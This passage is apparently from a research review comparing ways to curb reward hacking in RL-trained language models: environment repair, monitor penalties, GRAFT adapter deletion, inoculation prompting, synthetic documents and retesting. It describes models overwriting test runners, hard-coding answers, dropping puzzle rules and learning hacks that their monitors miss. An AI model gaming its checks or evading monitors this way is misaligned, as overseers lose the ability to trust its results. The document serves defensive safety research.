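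With published weights, whether obstruction is worthwhile depends heavily on how good the first correction was. Obstruction breaks even when $q$ is 20% and is worthwhile below that. But if there is a 50% chance that someone publishes an unlocked version early on, and this would return the risk of hacking to 40%, the expected harm avoided falls to $50,000. That is less than the $60,000 in other costs, so obstruction loses money even if the model never needs another correction.

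Nobody has measured $p_1$ or $C$ for reward hacking. The totals also combine burdens on different people. When a developer publishes a model, users bear the slower training and the failed corrections, and often the effects of the hacking too. Obstruction could therefore look worthwhile to the developer when it isn't overall, or the other way around.

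## Correcting reward hacking while keeping the model trainable

Developers can also reduce reward hacking by changing how a model trains, without making the finished weights hard to retrain. They can close the loophole, penalize hacks that a monitor detects, confine what the model learns from hacks to weights they later delete, or train with prompts that permit hacking. A developer choosing among them would want to know how much each one reduces hacking, whether the hacking returns under later training, and how well the model can still learn. Published experiments provide a lot of evidence about how much these methods reduce hacking, but very little about whether it returns.

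### Repairing the environment

Closing a loophole works well as long as it stays closed. *Steering RL Training* compared several methods on LeetCode problems using a small model, Qwen3-4B. The loophole let the model replace the function that runs the tests. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the model hacked on about 79% of new problems if the loophole had been open during training, and on almost none if it had been closed.

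The repair gives no lasting protection, though. Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of attempts before any of this training, yet hacking took over in every run within about 80 to 100 steps. This suggests that even a method that erased every trace of an earlier hack would not be enough by itself. The model would only be back where Qwen3-4B started, and a similar loophole could teach it to hack about as quickly.

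Reward hacking is harder to correct when the score comes from a reward model, a second model trained to grade answers. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers collected the exploits that a model had found in a clinical setting and retrained the reward model to correct them. The model then exploited the retrained reward model too. Its results on a separate benchmark rose at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising.

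Developers can also include easier problems in training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B ten times on each of several sets of coding problems. On the hardest set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, hacking took over in every run. On the easiest, where it initially solved 49%, hacking took over in 60% of runs and started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easy runs made little difference. The researchers suggest that easier problems provide more rewards for correct answers, which counteract the tendency to hack.

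### Penalizing detected hacks

If developers don't know where the loopholes are, they can use a monitor to look for hacking during training. The monitor may be a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations) or another language model acting as a judge. When it flags an attempt, the trainer can subtract a penalty from the reward or leave the attempt out of the update (screening).

A penalty has to make honest attempts pay better than hacks. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, a program earned half a point for compiling and three more for passing the tests, and the standard penalty was also three points. Suppose that the monitor judges any attempt correctly with probability $a$, and that the model's honest attempts succeed with probability $s$. The expected rewards are

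$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 3a \qquad\qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a).$$

Honest attempts pay better when

$$a > 1 - \frac{s}{2}.$$

The model was solving about 35% of problems when hacking began to rise sharply. At that rate, the monitor would have to be right more than 82.5% of the time for an honest attempt to earn more than a hack. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earns 1.25. The required accuracy falls as the problems get easier.

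This calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are random. Wong and colleagues simulated such monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. The simulated monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. With the real monitors, the model learned to write the kinds of hacks they tended to miss, and simple penalties failed to prevent hacking in most runs.

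The earlier comparison, *Steering RL Training*, was more encouraging. A penalty based on a probe reduced hacking to zero in all three runs. But the researchers had trained that probe on examples of the same loophole, and a developer won't have such examples for an unknown hack. Wong and colleagues used ten runs per method and trained their main probes on other data.

Larger penalties suppressed more hacking but made some runs collapse. In the harshest setting, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues got better results in two other environments by making the monitors more sensitive, using a stronger judge, screening instead of penalizing when the monitor was a probe, and adding easier problems. In medical conversations, where the hack was to agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, hacking fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a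 model trained without the loophole, and performance fell by at most 1.2 points. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the judge reduced invented facts by 86 points, but the probe by only 9.

Adding a reward for good behavior may not offset a reward for hacking. Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding gpt-oss-20b for following its written rules during training that also rewarded hacking, but this did not reduce the model's hacking.

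Neither comparison includes results from continued training with the monitor switched off. A penalty changes the reward without closing the loophole, so later training without the penalty restores the original incentive to hack.

### GRAFT: deleting the weights that learned to hack

A penalty also rewards the model for finding hacks that the monitor misses. GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning) is meant to avoid this. The monitor determines which weights learn from an attempt but doesn't affect the reward.

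In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, the developers freeze the original model and add two small sets of new weights to every layer. The retain adapter is meant to hold useful skills, and the forget adapter is meant to hold hacking. Each training step has four parts:

1. With both adapters active, the model attempts the tasks and earns the ordinary reward, even for hacks.
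2. The monitor flags the hacks it recognizes.
3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, and the trainer doubles their gradient to make up for the missing update to the retain adapter.
4. The model also practices on separate tasks that offer no way to hack, with only the retain adapter active. This helps it work well without the forget adapter.

After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

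GRAFT also changes how the trainer compares attempts at the same puzzle. In the earlier example, 7 of 16 programs hack, one solves the puzzle and 8 fail. Under ordinary GRPO, the honest solution has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. If the monitor flagged all seven hacks, the retain adapter would learn from the other nine attempts, whose advantages add up to −7, so it would learn mostly from failures. GRAFT calculates the mean score from only the unflagged attempts. The honest solution then has an advantage of about 1.78 and each failure about −0.22, so the nine advantages add up to zero.

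The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, after preliminary fine-tuning that left the model hacking in 4.7% of attempts. The monitor detected hacks that replaced the test with one that always passes. It missed hacks that removed the rule that each number must be used exactly once, and hacks that substituted an easier puzzle.

With a penalty, the model gave up the first hack but removed the rule in about 26% of its attempts. A developer relying on the monitor might have thought the model had stopped hacking. With GRAFT, the model used the detected hack in up to 38% of attempts before the developers deleted the forget adapter. Afterwards, it hacked in 1.6% of attempts, counting all kinds of hacks. The share of puzzles it solved when hacking was impossible rose from 60.2% to 79.2%. In a control run, the developers updated both adapters on every attempt and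 still deleted one at the end. That model hacked in about 22% of attempts, so deleting an adapter wasn't enough without the monitor's routing.

The hacks that the monitor missed never became common during GRAFT training, probably because the model was already earning full reward from the detected one, so this experiment doesn't show whether deletion removes missed hacks that the model has learned. In simpler experiments, the developers trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, on six toy tasks, such as answering questions about objects, where words like "indeed" and "actually" earned extra reward. In some of these tasks, the model kept using undetected hacks throughout training, and deletion still removed most of the hacking. But when the developers swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in an addition task, the final model hacked at a rate of about 60%.

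The developers also tried a supervised version of GRAFT on Qwen3-32B, using records of coding agents at work. Half the records contained hacking, and the developers labeled only a fifth of those. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt to look for exploits. The GRAFT model never hacked, while the original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked on roughly 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, most methods produced hacking on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the results give little evidence about which is best in ordinary use. Each method had only one training run.

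GRAFT can fail if the model stops making honest attempts, because the retain adapter then has no successes to learn from. It can also remove useful skills. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, so useful skills can end up in the forget adapter, and the developers then delete them along with the hacking. The reinforcement-learning experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, tasks with a single answer, and monitors based on simple rules. The developers haven't tested GRAFT with a language model as the judge. GRAFT needs some labeled hacks to work well. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tried a version without labels, which suppressed only about 63% of hacking.

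The developers didn't test whether hacking returns when the model trains again after deletion. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which used a related method on a model with 254 million weights. The researchers trained the model on Wikipedia while confining its knowledge of biology to certain weights, then deleted those weights. The model needed 92 million tokens of text to relearn biology, compared with 13 million after RMU, a method for removing knowledge from a model that has already been trained. A model whose training data had excluded biology and neighboring subjects also needed 92 million tokens to learn biology.

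So deletion worked about as well as never teaching the model biology. That is valuable protection against relearning a large body of facts, but it may help much less against reward hacking, which Qwen3-4B learned from almost nothing in 100 steps. Deletion also shouldn't obstruct later training. The GRAFT model did slightly better than the original on two other coding benchmarks, though nobody has measured how quickly it learns something new.

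### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that hacking is allowed or wanted, then leave out that instruction after training. This is meant to teach the model to hack only when the instruction is present, rather than in general.

This worked very well in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, where Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly 100% of attempts with the training prompt and in almost none without it. Other results are less consistent. In *Steering RL Training*, some runs ended with little hacking and others with almost complete hacking, and the most protective prompt also harmed coding performance the most. In the GRAFT paper, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT when half the puzzles had no loophole, but worse when every puzzle had one.

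Inoculation is also meant to keep a model that hacks its tests from misbehaving in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt also behaved worse in simulated tests of other misconduct, such as framing a colleague for a financial violation. Models trained with the prompt still learned to cheat, but their scores on the misconduct tests were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Africa and Holmes (2026) in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

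The main weakness is that the behavior remains in the model, where a similar prompt can bring it out. Africa and Holmes tried to prevent this by replacing the English instruction with a newly trained token that users can't type, and removing that token before deployment. They fine-tuned three models with 27 to 32 billion weights on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test, then gave them new programming problems. These are the results for OLMo-3.1-32B:

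| Method | Hard-coding with ordinary prompts (%) | Hard-coding when the prompt asks for it (%) | Correct programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.1 | 93.6 | not reported |
| Inoculation with an English prompt | 5.7 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Inoculation with the new token | 5.6 | 10.4 | 55.6 |
| GRAFT | 4.7 | 5.0 | 49.9 |

All three methods nearly eliminated hard-coding under ordinary prompts, but the English version of inoculation left it easy to trigger. Models trained with GRAFT wrote fewer correct programs, especially Gemma and Qwen. Gemma wrote correct programs 32% of the time with GRAFT, compared with 63% to 67% with the two inoculation methods, and the Qwen run with GRAFT failed almost completely.

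When Africa and Holmes put the token back, the unwanted behavior returned, so the token had hidden the behavior without removing it. Special tokens don't always hide it well. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), prompts that resembled the training prompts still increased misbehavior, often even when they had the opposite meaning. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* uses temporary weights instead of a prompt and reports stronger suppression with fewer unexpected triggers, although the basic version preserves less of what developers want the model to learn.

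None of these experiments measured how quickly an inoculated model relearns hacking. Because the behavior is still there, ordinary training on a task with a loophole might revive it quickly. The developer and anyone else who trained the model would have to add the inoculation prompt to every later training run.

### Teaching the message in advance

Jose and Stastny tested whether a model's inoculation could carry over into training that its developer doesn't control. They generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find and fix flaws in training environments. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on these documents, mixed with ordinary text, before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to hack. They aimed to prevent wider misalignment and didn't expect the documents to stop the hacking itself.

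The method seemed to work at first. The model described reward hacking favorably, even when another speaker argued against it, and it rated its own hacked answers more highly. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale combining ten measures, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the ordinary hacking runs. It also learned to hack sooner, and nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps.

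Synthetic documents can influence later training in other cases. When Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics (judging actions by their results), models that later learned to hack gave more consequentialist answers. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but have trouble overriding one the model already has, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one environment, and a company could use far more text than they did. Still, the result is a reason not to judge this kind of protection by what a model says before the later training begins.

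### Retesting after each update

Since none of these methods is known to last, a developer who uses them needs to test for hacking after every update, correct what the tests find, and test again before release. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and the assessment revealed several problems. AI agents could do some of the correcting. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, agents reduced ten kinds of alignment failure while largely preserving general capability.

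The routine depends on how good the tests are. Suppose that each update brings back hacking with probability $p$ and that testing detects it with probability $d$. If developers correct every case they detect, the chance that at least one of $n$ updates reaches users with undetected hacking is

$$1 - \left[1 - p(1-d)\right]^n.$$

With $p = 30\%$ and ten updates, this is about 26% if testing detects 90% of cases and about 80% if it detects half. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a modest weakness in the tests matters over many updates.

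Developers also shouldn't rely on the monitor they used in training, or on others like it. After Wong and colleagues trained models against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Checking answers against hidden tests that the model can't edit is a better safeguard, but it works only for tasks that have such tests.

Even a very good routine protects only the models whose trainers follow it. A company that trains a downloaded model on faulty tests may watch the reward rise without measuring hacking separately.

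### Training that the developer doesn't supervise

In that situation, obstruction has an advantage over the other methods because it is already in the weights when the company downloads the model. It can work even if the company doesn't know about reward hacking. Penalties (including the selective penalty that kept Qwen3-4B close to its original behavior), GRAFT and inoculation prompts work only if the person running the training applies them.

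Attempts to get the same benefit from an ordinary, trainable model have had limited success. The synthetic documents made matters worse. Khursheed and colleagues taught models never to game an evaluation, but those models still learned to hack. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to have beneficial traits, which persisted through some harmful fine-tuning, but they didn't test whether the traits would survive later training that rewards hacking.

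The advantage applies mainly to published weights, since developers of closed models and fine-tuning services run the training themselves. Someone who publishes a model can also release a monitor, repaired environments and a test for reward hacking. These would help a company that wants to avoid reward hacking, but other companies could ignore them.

Obstruction would help the second company only if it slowed the relearning of hacks and still let the company improve the model's programming ability. If it also prevented that improvement, the company would have good reason to remove the obstruction or choose another model, and then train on the same faulty tests.
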